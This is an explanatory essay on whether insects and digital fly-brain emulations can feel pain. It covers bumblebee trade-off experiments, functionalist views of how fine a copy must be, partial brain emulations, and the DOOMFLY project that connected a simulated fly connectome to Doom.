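Meeting six of eight criteria doesn't mean a 75 percent chance of pain, because the criteria overlap and some are much better evidence than others. Detecting damage, for instance, is weak evidence because almost any animal that moves needs to do it. The review found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion, but this is partly because many combinations of insect and criterion haven't been tested. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argued in 2022 that the worm *C. elegans* fails the criterion on integrative brain regions. Biologists have a complete map of the worm's wiring, so they are less likely to have overlooked such regions.

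Some evidence on flies suggests more than a fixed reflex. Hungry flies are less likely than well-fed ones to jump away from extreme heat. Headless flies still jump but don't show this difference, so the brain must be adjusting the response. According to *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, a 2023 review, fruit flies can learn to avoid an odor after a single pairing with an electric shock, and they remember it 24 hours later. They can also learn to link a signal to a shock that follows after a gap, which requires them to hold some trace of the signal in memory.

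*The Case for Insect Consciousness*, an Asterisk article by the philosopher Bob Fischer, reports that flies that had lost a leg began trying to escape from a surface at 38°C, whereas uninjured flies tolerated it up to 42°C. Painkillers also change flies' responses to harm. A skeptic can reply that nerves may become more sensitive after an injury, or less sensitive under a drug, without the fly feeling anything.

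In the best-known trade-off experiment, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues let 41 bumblebees choose among four feeders (*Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, 2022). Two feeders always held a 40 percent sugar solution, and the other two held 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent, depending on the group. Each bee encountered the feeders first at room temperature, then with the two that always held 40 percent heated to 55°C, which is hot enough to be harmful.

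Heating two of four equally sweet feeders cut their share of the bees' visits from 50 to 30 percent. The bees were more willing to feed from the hot feeders when the alternatives were less sweet. They also learned to use colors or positions to choose, and the average number of times they landed without feeding fell from 2.45 on their first trip to 1.09 on their last. Gibbons and colleagues take this as evidence that the bees' brains weighed remembered sugar against remembered heat.

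The statistical support for the trade-off is modest, resting on 32 bees and a P value of 0.039. If there were no such effect, a result at least this strong would arise about 4 percent of the time. Every bee also met the unheated feeders first, so experience as well as heat may have changed its behavior, though experience wouldn't easily explain why the change depended on the alternatives. Read and Nityananda published a critique of the study in 2026. The team replied that the interaction between heat and sugar was well supported and that simple signal detection theory could not explain it. Even if the result is secure, a brain could weigh heat against sugar without feeling either, and Gibbons and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment is not a formal proof of pain.

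In newer experiments, researchers have looked for other signs of feeling. Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024), in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, touched bees on one antenna with a probe heated to 65°C. In the next two minutes, the bees groomed that antenna more than the other one, and more than bees touched with an unheated probe did. People had often claimed that insects never tend an injured body part. Key had treated the lack of such behavior in fish as a sign that they feel no pain, so by his own reasoning the bees' grooming should be some evidence that bees do.

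*The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence of mood-like states. In one experiment, bees learned that a blue target offered sugar and a green one didn't. They hesitated at a turquoise target, but less so if they had just received a tiny, unexpected drop of sugar. This "optimism" depends on dopamine. After a simulated predator attack, bees treated ambiguous signals more warily. Bumblebees also repeatedly rolled small balls without any reward, and young bees did so more than old ones, as with play in many vertebrates.

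Chittka and colleagues think such findings make it increasingly probable that insects have some kind of experience. They also rightly caution that behavior resembling despair may not involve the brain. Animals that cannot escape repeated shocks often stop trying, even when escape becomes possible, but researchers have produced the same behavior in headless cockroaches and in rats with severed spinal cords. Responses that involve the intact brain, such as the flies' response to hunger, are therefore stronger evidence of experience than behavior that only looks like distress.

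### Is only the primate evidence good enough?

Scientists usually find out whether a person is conscious of something by asking. In an essay for Nautilus, LeDoux recalls a physicist who insisted that animals are obviously conscious and cited his dog. LeDoux answers that intuition and analogy aren't enough, and that nobody really knows scientifically what, if anything, other animals experience.

Primates offer the best substitute for asking an animal what it experiences. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field but can point to objects there with surprising accuracy, a condition called blindsight. In 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig tested monkeys with similar damage. The monkeys could touch lights in the affected area, but generally signaled "no light" when given that option. Because a monkey's visual system is so much like ours,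 it is reasonable to think the monkeys didn't consciously see those lights but do consciously see in the undamaged area. No experiment on flies supports such a direct comparison with humans.

This makes the evidence better in primates, but other evidence still counts. Anyone who requires spoken reports has to exclude monkeys too. In 2020 a team led by Andreas Nieder trained two crows to report whether they had seen a faint light, and found neurons whose activity followed the crows' reports and not just the light's brightness. Birch and colleagues (2020) describe a scientific consensus, expressed in the Cambridge Declaration of 2012, that all mammals and birds, and other creatures such as octopuses, have brains complex enough to support consciousness.

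Demanding evidence of that kind has led to serious mistakes about humans. Weir notes that surgeons commonly operated on newborn babies without anesthesia before the 1980s, partly because they assumed newborns felt no meaningful pain. The babies couldn't report their pain, but their stress hormones and brain activity were evidence of it. How strong evidence must be to justify acting on it depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do, so that threshold doesn't mark a natural boundary between primates and other animals.

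### Does pain count without self-awareness?

Even if flies feel pain, a defender of the primate threshold can say that the pain doesn't matter unless the fly is aware of itself. Kant thought that animals lack self-consciousness and that people owe them nothing directly. In his view, cruelty to a dog was wrong mainly because it makes people more likely to be cruel to one another.

A stronger modern argument comes from contractualism, which treats morality as a set of rules that rational agents could agree on. Peter Carruthers defended a version of it in *The Animals Issue* (1992). On this view, a fly has no moral standing of its own because it can't propose a rule, follow one or complain that someone has broken it. The argument explains why people have duties to one another that no animal has. But newborn babies can't do these things either. Contractualists can extend protection to babies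 for other reasons, such as their parents' needs and social stability, but these leave out the most obvious reason not to hurt a baby, which is the pain the baby would feel.

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer argued that the capacity to suffer is enough to give a being interests, and that similar interests deserve equal weight regardless of species. A being doesn't need to think "this is happening to me" for pain to be bad for it. Merker draws a similar distinction using an old Indian scale of sentience, in which "I am affected by this which is so" comes before any reflection on the self. He calls reflective awareness a luxury of certain big-brained species, which even they have only intermittently.

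Self-awareness may matter more to whether killing is wrong than to whether causing pain is wrong. In 1972 Michael Tooley argued that only something with a concept of itself as continuing through time has a serious right to life. He still thought it wrong to torture a newborn kitten, which has no such concept. If he was right, deleting an emulated fly painlessly might not seriously wrong it, but burning it repeatedly might.

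Self-awareness also doesn't cleanly separate primates from other animals. Chimpanzees can learn to recognize themselves in a mirror, but most monkeys don't do so without training. Some cleaner wrasse, which are small reef fish, try to scrape off a mark they can see only in a mirror, though biologists disagree about what this shows.

In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Shelly Kagan defends a view between Singer's and the personhood views. He thinks moral status comes in degrees and depends on a being's psychological capacities, so the same amount of pain counts for more in a person than in a mouse. Singer thinks it counts equally in both, although he accepts that a person can suffer in ways a mouse can't, such as by dreading next week.

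Kagan's view fits the common intuition that a person matters more than a fly. But if better minds make pain count for more, a brilliant person's headache might matter more than anyone else's. Kagan tries to limit this awkward implication by suggesting that in practice people should recognize only a few broad levels of status. Even a being with low status matters somewhat. Suppose, for illustration, that a fly's pain counts one ten-thousandth as much as the same pain in a person. If harms to different individuals add up, a laboratory that caused this pain in 10,000 sentient fly copies would do as much harm as one that caused it in a single person.

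### Why not count neurons?

Neuron counts seem to offer an objective way to set moral weights. If moral weight were proportional to neuron count, one human would count as much as about 614,000 flies, but one elephant would count as much as three humans.

Counting neurons also gives them all equal weight, though they aren't equally important. About 69 billion of a human's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, yet people born without a cerebellum are plainly conscious, though they have trouble with movement and speech. Removing a hemisphere takes away about half of a patient's cortex, but nobody concludes that the patient's pain now matters half as much. Merker thinks consciousness depends on how neural systems are arranged. In his view, a jellyfish lacks it because its nerve net has the wrong structure, not because the net is too simple.

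Neuron count gives even stranger results for simulations. By that measure, the human-sized Fudan network would matter as much as a person, and over half a million times as much as a perfect copy of a fly's brain, even if nothing in the network worked as a feeling brain does.

Neuron counts are somewhat relevant. A larger brain can usually distinguish more situations and remember more, and may be capable of grief or dread as well as pain. That is a reason to think humans can be harmed in more ways than flies can, but we can infer little from it about how bad a burn feels to a fly, or whether it feels like anything.

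### From a living fly to its copy

The chance that a copied fly feels something is the product of three probabilities:

P(copy feels) = P(living fly feels) × P(computation can suffice, if it does) × P(copy is accurate enough, if both hold)

The formula leaves aside the possibility that a copy has feelings the original never had. The animal's complexity mainly affects the chance that the living fly feels. In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the chance that fruit flies are conscious at between 10 and 25 percent. Someone who chose 20 percent, and who saw a 50 percent chance that computation can suffice for feeling, would give a perfect copy a 10 percent chance of feeling something and an imperfect copy a lower chance.

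If a living fly may be sentient and computation can suffice for feeling, the simplicity of a fly's brain doesn't rule out feeling in a faithful copy. Someone who gave the copy no chance of feeling on grounds of complexity alone would have to be certain that living flies feel nothing, and every theory that implies this is disputed. A living mouse is much more likely to feel than a living fly. Key and Merker disagree about fish and about the role of the cortex, but neither of their theories gives any reason to think that only primates can feel.

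## How accurate must the copy be?

If living flies feel pain, and computation can be enough for feeling, then whether a copied fly feels pain depends on how accurate the copy is. *Can software suffer?* (2014) quotes Sandberg's description of an emulation as having all the brain's relevant functions "on some level of description". Functionalists agree that functions are what matter, but they disagree about the level at which a copy must reproduce them.

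### Coarse and fine functionalism

Coarse-grained functionalists think feeling depends on broad functions, such as evaluating harm and using the result to choose an action, and not on the mechanism that performs them. Fine-grained functionalists think it also depends on how the brain performs them, perhaps down to the chemistry inside its cells.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from computing. Bubble sort puts a list in order by repeatedly swapping neighboring items, while merge sort splits the list, sorts the pieces and joins them together. Both produce the same sorted list, so the two programs are equivalent unless the method matters.

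In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) calls the coarse view "large-scale computational functionalism". According to global workspace theory, which fits this view, information becomes conscious when it wins a competition to enter a central "workspace" and is then broadcast to the brain's systems for memory, planning and action. A group that included Birch found no obvious technical barrier to building a minimal workspace in software. If the theory is right, a very simple program might therefore be conscious, which many people find hard to believe. Birch suggests this could be a sign that the theories are immature, but he still thinks the coarse view is a realistic possibility.

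A finer-grained view is that feeling depends on the pattern of spikes, which is close to Chalmers's suggestion that the level of neurons is probably detailed enough. But some computation also happens inside individual neurons. Birch describes how the worm *C. elegans* steers toward a smell using a single neuron. One part of the cell's axon tracks the position of the worm's head as it sweeps from side to side, another part tracks the strength of the smell, and the cell combines the two. A model that treats this neuron as a single point would leave out that calculation. Modelers can fix this by dividing the neuron into compartments, so the example supports a more detailed model but doesn't show that feeling needs chemistry.

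Godfrey-Smith goes further. According to *Minds, machines, and molecules*, he thinks sentience depends on the small-scale activities of living things, including their scale, context and randomness. In his view, a machine without these activities is a poor candidate for sentience, whatever its broad functions. Daniel Dennett similarly suggested that it may matter for intelligence that neurons have to compete for energy. *Questioning computationalism* replies that programmers have simulated competition for decades. That reply works if competition matters only because it changes the signals neurons send, but not if the cell has to be at real risk of running out of energy. The view that real risk is necessary is closer to Seth's biological naturalism than to functionalism.

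Each view implies a different minimum on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of detail:

| What feeling depends on | What a copy has to reproduce | Coarsest level that could be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Broad functions | Evaluating harm, choosing actions and so on, by any mechanism | 1 to 3 |
| The pattern of spikes | When each neuron fires and how its synapses change | 4, or 5 if events inside a neuron's branches affect its firing |
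| Chemistry below the spikes | Neuromodulators, metabolism, proteins and perhaps their location in the cell | 6 to 9 |
| The randomness of single molecules | The position and random behavior of each molecule | 10 |

The 2007 workshop's preference for levels 4 to 6 is little evidence of which row is right, because participants were considering what is needed to reproduce a brain's activity, not whether the copy would feel anything.

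A detailed model can also lack broad functions that even a coarse functionalist would require. Shiu and colleagues' fly model works at roughly level 4, but it has no learning or hunger, functions that a much simpler program could have.

One possible test of which level matters comes from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who proposes replacing part of a person's brain with an implant that does the same job, then asking whether their experience has changed. If someone with an artificial visual cortex reported that they no longer saw anything, that might suggest that silicon cannot support visual experience. Birch objects that the implant might just have failed to copy some small-scale function. If the person reported no change, the experience might depend on another part of the brain, or the person's introspection might have become unreliable. So one such test wouldn't settle the question even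 in humans, and it wouldn't work on flies because they can't report their experience.

### One fly in four versions

The table applies the eight pain criteria that Birch's team proposed for animals to four hypothetical copies of the same fly, each with something added to the previous one.

| Version | What the laboratory adds | Pain criteria the copy could newly meet |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring-only fly | The measured connections, with identical neurons | Brain regions that combine information; pathways that carry harm signals to them |
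| Measured-cell fly | The electrical properties of each type of neuron | None |
| Modulated fly | Neuromodulators, internal states and learning | A response to harm that painkilling chemicals can change; trade-offs; learning from harm |
| Embodied fly | A full body with muscles, sensors and hormones | Sensors that detect damage; tending an injury; valuing painkillers when injured |

The wiring-only fly is much like the model in Eon's demonstration. Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026) presents the model's success as evidence that the wiring holds a great deal of information. That is true for some reflexes, but the "91% behavior accuracy" Eon claims is the score from Shiu and colleagues' tests. It doesn't mean that the virtual fly behaves like a real one 91 percent of the time.

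A wiring-only fly would have the connections of the central complex, which Barron and Klein think helps an insect model itself moving through its surroundings. But it could have those connections without having the model. A general anesthetic can make a person unconscious without changing which neurons connect to which, so you can't tell from even a perfect connectome whether the brain it came from was conscious. If feeling depends on the pattern of spikes, errors like the unrealistic odor responses in Minnick and colleagues' model are a good reason to doubt that a wiring-only fly feels what a real fly feels.

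The measured-cell fly should behave more realistically from moment to moment. Its neurons could be active at rest, so a signal that works by lifting inhibition would have an effect. It might also track which way it is facing, as a living fly does with a patch of activity that moves around a ring of neurons. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* treats this moving patch as one of the things a real upload should show.

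Measuring the cells would be slow. To learn how one type of neuron turns inputs into outputs, researchers guide a glass electrode into a single living cell. A male fly's brain has about 8,500 cell types, so measuring five properties for each would take over 42,000 measurements, even if researchers measured only one cell of each type.

None of the eight criteria covers this, because Birch's team wrote them for living animals, whose neurons already work properly. But for someone who thinks spikes are what matter, measuring the cells may be the most important improvement.

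The modulated fly is the first version that could treat the same event as better or worse depending on its own condition. It could tolerate more heat when hungry, calm down after a threat, and avoid an odor that once came with a shock. Sentience requires experiences that feel good or bad, so adding modulation matters a great deal even to a coarse functionalist. The wiring-only fly has circuits that let bitter tastes suppress feeding, but one signal blocking another is a very simple kind of evaluation.

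Current models are a long way from this, although M2now's *Flies In The Machine* quotes Andregg calling Eon's fly "a real uploaded animal".

How much the body adds is more contentious. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in *Consciousness in Action* (1998) that a conscious subject needs a unified perspective on the world and its own body, and that this unity depends on acting intentionally. Birch thinks the argument is inconclusive because we can't rule out fragmented consciousness. He also doubts that a real body provides anything that a rich enough virtual one couldn't. People dream vividly while most of their muscles are paralyzed, and can feel pain in an amputated limb, which gives some support to the view that consciousness doesn't need a working body at every moment. But these people's brains developed in a body, so these experiences don't show that a brain could feel without ever having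 had one.

A laboratory can make these additions in a different order. Eon and Minnick's team gave bodies to wiring-only brains, which is much easier than measuring thousands of cell types. The resulting flies look more alive than a bodiless model with accurate cells and neuromodulators would, but the bodiless model might be more likely to feel something.

### Could a flawed copy suffer?

A model can be a bad copy of a fly and still have feelings. People with severe amnesia feel pain even though they can't form lasting memories of it, so a copy that can't learn might also feel pain. If errors in the wiring gave a copy different preferences from the original fly, it would be a poor emulation of that individual, but it might still feel pain when burned.

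Sandberg told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that flawed scans of human brains might produce "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". The same worry applies to animals, and a damaged copy might suffer in ways that the living animal doesn't. If modelers mistook an inhibitory connection for an excitatory one in a circuit that responds to harm, as they easily could with glutamate in flies, the harm signal could stay on after the harm had ended. The copy might also lack the chemicals that can dampen a living fly's response to injury, and be unable to move away or eventually die.

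The opposite argument is that errors are more likely to remove feeling than to make it worse. Suffering is presumably an organized state, and a random fault is more likely to disrupt that state than to produce worse suffering. In a generalized seizure, neurons across much of the brain fire intensely together, and the person usually loses consciousness. So a model with a lot of abnormal activity isn't necessarily in great distress. The parts a model leaves out may also be the ones that make feeling possible. If pain needs neuromodulators to mark an event as bad, a fly emulation that copies only the wiring could have a harm signal that never switched off and still feel nothing.

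Each argument seems right about some errors. A model that leaves out whole systems, such as neuromodulators and learning, is probably less likely to feel anything. A model that includes those systems but sets their strengths wrongly is more worrying, because it might be able to suffer without the normal limits on suffering. Small mistakes could therefore do the most harm in the modulated fly. Greater accuracy makes a copy more likely to feel something, but it also reduces the risk that its feelings are unlike any real fly's.

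In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. BioEdge quotes him as saying that people should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original. This is a sensible starting point for an accurate copy, but the analogy may be misleading for a flawed one, which might be distressed by conditions that suit a living fly or unaffected by treatment that would torment one.

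### When is a copy's behavior evidence of feeling?

Birch calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence suggests a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore, and is good enough to help people design precautions. He would include a neuron-by-neuron copy of an insect if it showed the same behavior that makes the living insect a candidate. He accepts that feeling might depend on details too small to affect behavior, but thinks we shouldn't risk assuming that the copy feels nothing.

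His rule depends on the behavior coming from copied mechanisms. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* compares a brain emulation to a Nintendo 64 emulator. Nobody has to teach the emulator how each game should look. Similarly, if a copied fly tended an injured leg without being programmed or trained to, the most likely explanation would be that the copy had reproduced whatever makes living flies do this.

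A simple example is a Lego robot that OpenWorm's programmers connected to an early model of the worm's nervous system in 2014. Touching its nose sensor stopped it from moving forward, and stimulating its food sensor made it advance. According to Birch, nobody had deliberately programmed these responses. They are weak evidence of anything like feeling, since a toy car with a bumper switch can also stop when it hits a wall, but they provide some information about the worm's wiring.

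Behavior that designers build in is much weaker evidence of sentience. Birch describes a robotic patient at Imperial College London that makes pained faces when someone presses on it, so that doctors can learn how much force to use. The faces aren't evidence of pain, because the designers programmed the robot to make them. Birch calls the wider difficulty the gaming problem. A system may satisfy the criteria for sentience because it, or its designer, has information about what people find convincing. Language models have this problem because they learn from huge amounts of human writing about feelings. Birch thinks neuron-by-neuron emulations don't have it.

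The difference is easy to see with numbers. Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance that a fly model is accurate enough to feel, if living flies feel and computation can suffice. You expect an accurate enough copy to tend its injuries 90 percent of the time, and an inadequate one to do so 15 percent of the time. If the copy then tends an injury without anyone having trained it to, the chance that it is accurate enough rises to

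(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.6, or 60 percent

Now suppose engineers trained a controller to make the fly tend its injuries. An inadequate model would do so just as reliably as an accurate one, so the behavior leaves the chance that the model is accurate at 20 percent. If a perfect copy has a 10 percent chance of feeling something, as in the earlier illustrative estimate, the chance for this copy would be 6 percent in the first case and 2 percent in the second.

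The figures also depend on which kind of functionalism you accept. If you think feeling needs chemistry below the level of spikes, you should expect many models to tend an injury without having that chemistry. Raising the 15 percent to 60 percent, for example, lowers the result to 27 percent.

A trained controller can make a simulated animal look lifelike even if the copied brain connected to it is inaccurate. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that trained controllers move the body of Eon's fly, so a short script could replace the brain model and the video would look much the same. The script would make the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, told The Transmitter in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the virtual body in this way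 might produce a walking fly. Shiu partly agreed, and said he might prefer to call Eon's fly a "digital twin" or an "embodied model".

If such a fly limped after an injury, the limp could come entirely from the controller, which was trained on recordings of real flies. But when Eon's fly stops walking and starts grooming, the copied wiring has helped cause the switch, so choices like this can still be evidence about the brain model.

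Researchers can check where a behavior comes from by replacing the copied brain with something else. Reviewers wanted Tuthill and his colleagues to try a random network and a shuffled connectome in their worm-brained fly. If the fly walked equally well with either, the worm's particular wiring would have made no difference. One reviewer noted that the worm's nervous system also produces rhythms, so the trained network might have been using them. Another asked how anyone could have spotted the problem if the brain had been a fly's. Researchers could again scramble the connections, which helped Minnick's team, and could also compare the activity of the model's neurons with recordings from living flies.

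A trained system's behavior can still be evidence if the builders didn't fit or train the system to produce that behavior, or give it examples to imitate. Birch imagines virtual creatures that evolve over thousands of generations in a realistic world and begin to tend their wounds, although nobody selected them for it and they have never encountered a real insect. He would treat them as sentience candidates. Copied models also usually involve some fitting. Shiu and colleagues tuned their model to make strong sugar drive a feeding neuron, so that response is no evidence that the model is accurate.

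### Parts of brains

Most models of mammal brains copy only part of the brain, such as a cortical column, a narrow cylinder of tissue that runs through all the layers of the cortex. Sandberg and Bostrom call such copies partial brain emulations. Could a simulated piece of rat cortex, like the Blue Brain Project's, feel pain by itself?

Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini have discussed the possibility of "islands of awareness", conscious subjects that can neither perceive the world nor act in it. So a column's lack of senses and muscles doesn't rule out experience. But most of the theories discussed so far give other reasons for doubt. Merker thinks the brainstem makes experience possible, and a column doesn't have one. It also lacks the connections between separate sensory regions that Key thinks experience requires, and it has nowhere to broadcast information to, as a global workspace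 would. A theory that requires only local feedback between neurons would be more favorable to the idea that a column is conscious. Even then, the column might have a fragment of visual experience that was neither pleasant nor unpleasant, which would make it conscious but not sentient.

Scientists face a similar question about brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. In *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* (2024), Birch points out that current organoids, like brain-dead humans, lack a working brainstem, and that people generally agree brain-dead humans aren't sentient. He proposes that an organoid becomes a sentience candidate if it has a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulates arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking.

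The rule would exclude a simulation of an isolated cortical column. The random noise that often replaces a column's missing inputs keeps its neurons active but doesn't regulate arousal. Simulating more cortex wouldn't change this. The 2024 Blue Brain model has about 30 times as many neurons as a fly brain, but it contains only cortex. An accurate copy of a whole fly brain would be a better candidate for sentience, because it would include the fly's systems for arousal, evaluation and choosing actions.

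Some partial copies are harder to dismiss. A copy of a fly's brain without its nerve cord is incomplete, but a person with a severed spinal cord can still feel a headache. People who lose a whole cerebral hemisphere also remain conscious. If an accurate copy of a whole mouse brain could feel, a copy with one hemisphere and an intact brainstem probably could too.

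## Could the digital fly that was made to play Doom have been harmed?

On September 6, 2026, three days after *Cell* published the male fly connectome, a software engineer named Alex Wormuth announced that he was training a simulated fly brain to play Doom, a 1993 video game about shooting monsters. Gizmodo (2026) reported that his program stimulated two of the simulated brain's dopamine neurons whenever the game character took damage. The corresponding neurons in a living fly help it learn to avoid things that hurt it. At least one Reddit user concluded that people were torturing a virtual fly.

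### How DOOMFLY works

Wormuth's program, DOOMFLY, turns each frame of the game into signals for the fly's photoreceptors, the light-sensing cells of the eye. According to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026), brightness goes to 3,335 cells of types R1 to R6, and color goes to 811 cells of type R8. The signals enter a network of about 166,700 neurons, and the program converts the network's activity into commands to turn, advance or shoot. Because flies have no neurons for firing a gun, Wormuth had to choose which activity would produce the command to shoot.

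The two dopamine neurons are of the type PPL101. PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* explains that the pulse they receive changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections to MBON11, a neuron that carries signals out of the mushroom body, the fly's center for smell and learning. The whole network has about 25.6 million connections between pairs of neurons, so the pulse alters roughly one in 6,000 of them. According to Infobae's *Una copia digital del cerebro de una mosca ya juega Doom* (2026), only damage that doesn't kill the character triggers the pulse, so the character's death, which a viewer might think the worst moment in the game, doesn't trigger it.

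Wormuth warned that there was no evidence yet that the model was learning to survive longer, and that an earlier version had failed conditioning tests, which check whether a model changes its response to something after punishment. The game runs day and night on a public livestream, and after thousands of rounds the character still wasn't surviving. Wormuth says in Interia's *Cyfrowy klon muchy trafił do gier. Internauci tworzą szalone projekty* that the fly had killed one enemy, but he doubts it understood that this was its goal.

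The model may have failed to learn because the picture hardly reached the rest of the brain. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) documents a related project that connects the same wiring to a webcam and a small walking machine. Both projects use the integrate-and-fire neurons and constants from Shiu and colleagues' model. But in a living fly, the cells in the first stages of vision signal through smooth changes in voltage rather than spikes, and the photoreceptors inhibit the main cells they connect to. A model neuron that starts out silent can't fire any less, so inhibiting it has no effect.

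To solve this, Wormuth fed a constant 12 millivolts into the lamina, the layer behind the photoreceptors. By the equations given earlier, that input would bring a resting neuron to its threshold in about 17.5 milliseconds. The neuron would then fire about 50 times a second without any other input, giving the photoreceptors activity to suppress. Even so, DOOMFLY's notes reportedly describe its "biological readouts" as silent in response to images. The developers of the related project found the same problem in their model. The signal stopped one layer after the lamina, and the neurons that should have carried it onward fired 0.9 times a second regardless of the camera's input.

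They also found a fault in the circuits for smell and memory. Any stimulus above about 7 millivolts made some 410 neurons fire 400 times a second without ever stopping. That is close to the limit of about 455 set by the model's 2.2-millisecond pause after each spike. Unlike real neurons, these don't tire. DOOMFLY probably has the same fault, because it uses the same wiring and constants. If so, its mushroom body may be in much the same state whatever is on the screen. The dopamine pulse would then change much the same connections every time, so the model couldn't learn to link damage to any particular sight.

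### The other games

Other programmers soon connected the male fly's wiring to more games. Jessica Paquette used it to control Mario in Super Mario 64, where he jumped and ran into a wall again and again. Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, used it to fly a virtual insect around Minecraft. Another developer had it play Pong and found that it didn't learn. *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn’t Learn* (Downes, 2026) quotes the developer's explanation that a wiring diagram "isn't automatically a working circuit for a task it wasn't built for."

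Wormuth also built Stonkfly, which trades bitcoin. According to Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra*, the program splits a price chart between the fly's two simulated eyes. A profit activates 15 reward neurons, and a loss activates two neurons that respond to unpleasant stimuli. Wormuth gave the program $100, and after a day it had gained one dollar.

*Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that in all these projects the developer chooses the neuron equations, the inputs, the outputs and any learning rule. Those choices can affect the behavior more than the wiring does.

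### What PPL101 does in a living fly

A living fly has one PPL101 neuron on each side of its brain. When the fly smells something, a small share of its Kenyon cells fire. If an electric shock follows, PPL101 releases dopamine, which weakens the connections from those Kenyon cells to MBON11. MBON11 normally encourages the fly to approach, so the fly is more likely to turn away the next time it meets that smell. The fly also learns to avoid the smell if researchers activate the dopamine neurons directly instead of shocking it.

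DOOMFLY's design is therefore a reasonable imitation of how a fly learns from punishment. But a signal that teaches an animal to avoid something isn't necessarily an unpleasant feeling, and activating the PPL101 neurons doesn't always teach avoidance. If researchers present a smell just after activating these neurons, instead of just before, the fly later approaches the smell, as though it signaled relief. Other neurons in the same group respond to rewards as well as punishments.

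Dopamine has many other functions in flies, including in movement and motivation (Xie, Ho and colleagues, 2018, *A Genetic Toolkit for Dissecting Dopamine Circuit Function in Drosophila*). Marquis and Wilson (2022) recorded three types of dopamine neuron whose activity was linked to the fly's walking speed. PPL101 may not be one of the three, but these findings make it hard to treat dopamine activity in general as a sign of pain.

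Press accounts of DOOMFLY disagree about what the pulse represents. PlayGround.ru describes it as a punishment, and Infobae as a reward or reinforcement. Interia says it follows a kill, which contradicts Wormuth's account. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) describes a system that rewards survival and punishes mistakes. If the model feels anything, whether the pulse feels good or bad depends not on these labels but on what the pulse does to the rest of the network.

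Functionalists think a state is pain because of the role it plays in linking injury to self-protection. DOOMFLY's pulse follows a drop in a game character's health, but nobody has shown that it makes the model avoid anything. A failed learning test doesn't rule out pain, as the amnesia example showed, but learning from damage is the only part of pain's role that Wormuth tried to build.

Researchers have run a similar experiment on living flies. UC San Diego describes a virtual-reality arena in which a tethered fly beats its wings and the scene moves as if it were flying freely. An infrared laser heats the fly when it faces one image, and the fly can escape the heat by turning toward another. The heat acts on the fly's body, and its brain can link the heat to what it sees. DOOMFLY's pulse, by contrast, goes straight to the two dopamine cells, bypassing the neurons that detect heat or injury.

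The evidence that DOOMFLY suffers is no better than the evidence that Stonkfly, the trading fly, enjoys its profits. If activating two punishment neurons were enough to cause suffering, activating 15 reward neurons should be enough to cause pleasure. A programmer could then give any of these flies a happy life by stimulating its reward neurons all day, which few people would believe.

### How people reacted

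The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault rejected the worry, writing that "virtual fly brains are not conscious" and that there was no fly "Torment Nexus", an internet joke about engineers who build something a science fiction novel warned against. His first reason was that most of the projects whose code he could find lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly, for example, had been trained so heavily on one song that it made little use of what it saw. He also pointed out that a connectome leaves out synapse strengths and the cells' electrical properties.

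Qubit said just as firmly that nothing conscious suffers in any of these projects. One of its reasons is that a connectome is a map, not a live recording of a working brain. That is true of the file people download, which does nothing by itself, but DOOMFLY is a running program in which simulated neurons affect one another. Qubit's other reason, that the models reproduce only a fraction of what neurons do, is better. One person still felt sorry enough for the flies to build them a heaven with flowering meadows and endless fruit trees.

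The technology blogger Matt Webb was uneasy for a different reason. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (2026), he says the connectome is unlikely to be sentient, and he doesn't imagine a trapped fly being tormented in software. But he thinks sentience comes in degrees, with ants only just above rocks. He also thinks the connectome deserves some respect because it came from a living animal and because there is a small chance that future sentient software will descend from it. He asks how people will treat a copied cat or human baby if they joke about a copied fly now.

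Webb wouldn't stop the experiments, and says it would be absurd to, given how many living flies scientists have bred and used. He wants people to begin practicing respect and gratitude toward such models, even in very small ways. His concern resembles Kant's about cruelty to dogs, because it is mostly about how the treatment affects people's habits, and it could be right even if DOOMFLY feels nothing. His point about descent is weaker as an argument about the present model, since the ancestor of something sentient need not be sentient.

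Webb also guesses that a sentient AI would have to run continuously as a single system and learn from experience, though he calls his guesses highly speculative. DOOMFLY comes closer to this than most of the other demonstrations because it runs around the clock and changes some of its connections, but changing connections isn't the same as learning.

### Do Mineault's reasons justify certainty?

Mineault's reasons, such as the missing synapse strengths, make it very unlikely that DOOMFLY felt anything, but they don't rule it out. They are mainly about the simulation's accuracy, which is one of the three factors in the formula used earlier. The other two are whether living flies feel anything and whether computation can be enough for feeling. Someone who is sure that the answer to either question is no can also be sure that DOOMFLY felt nothing.

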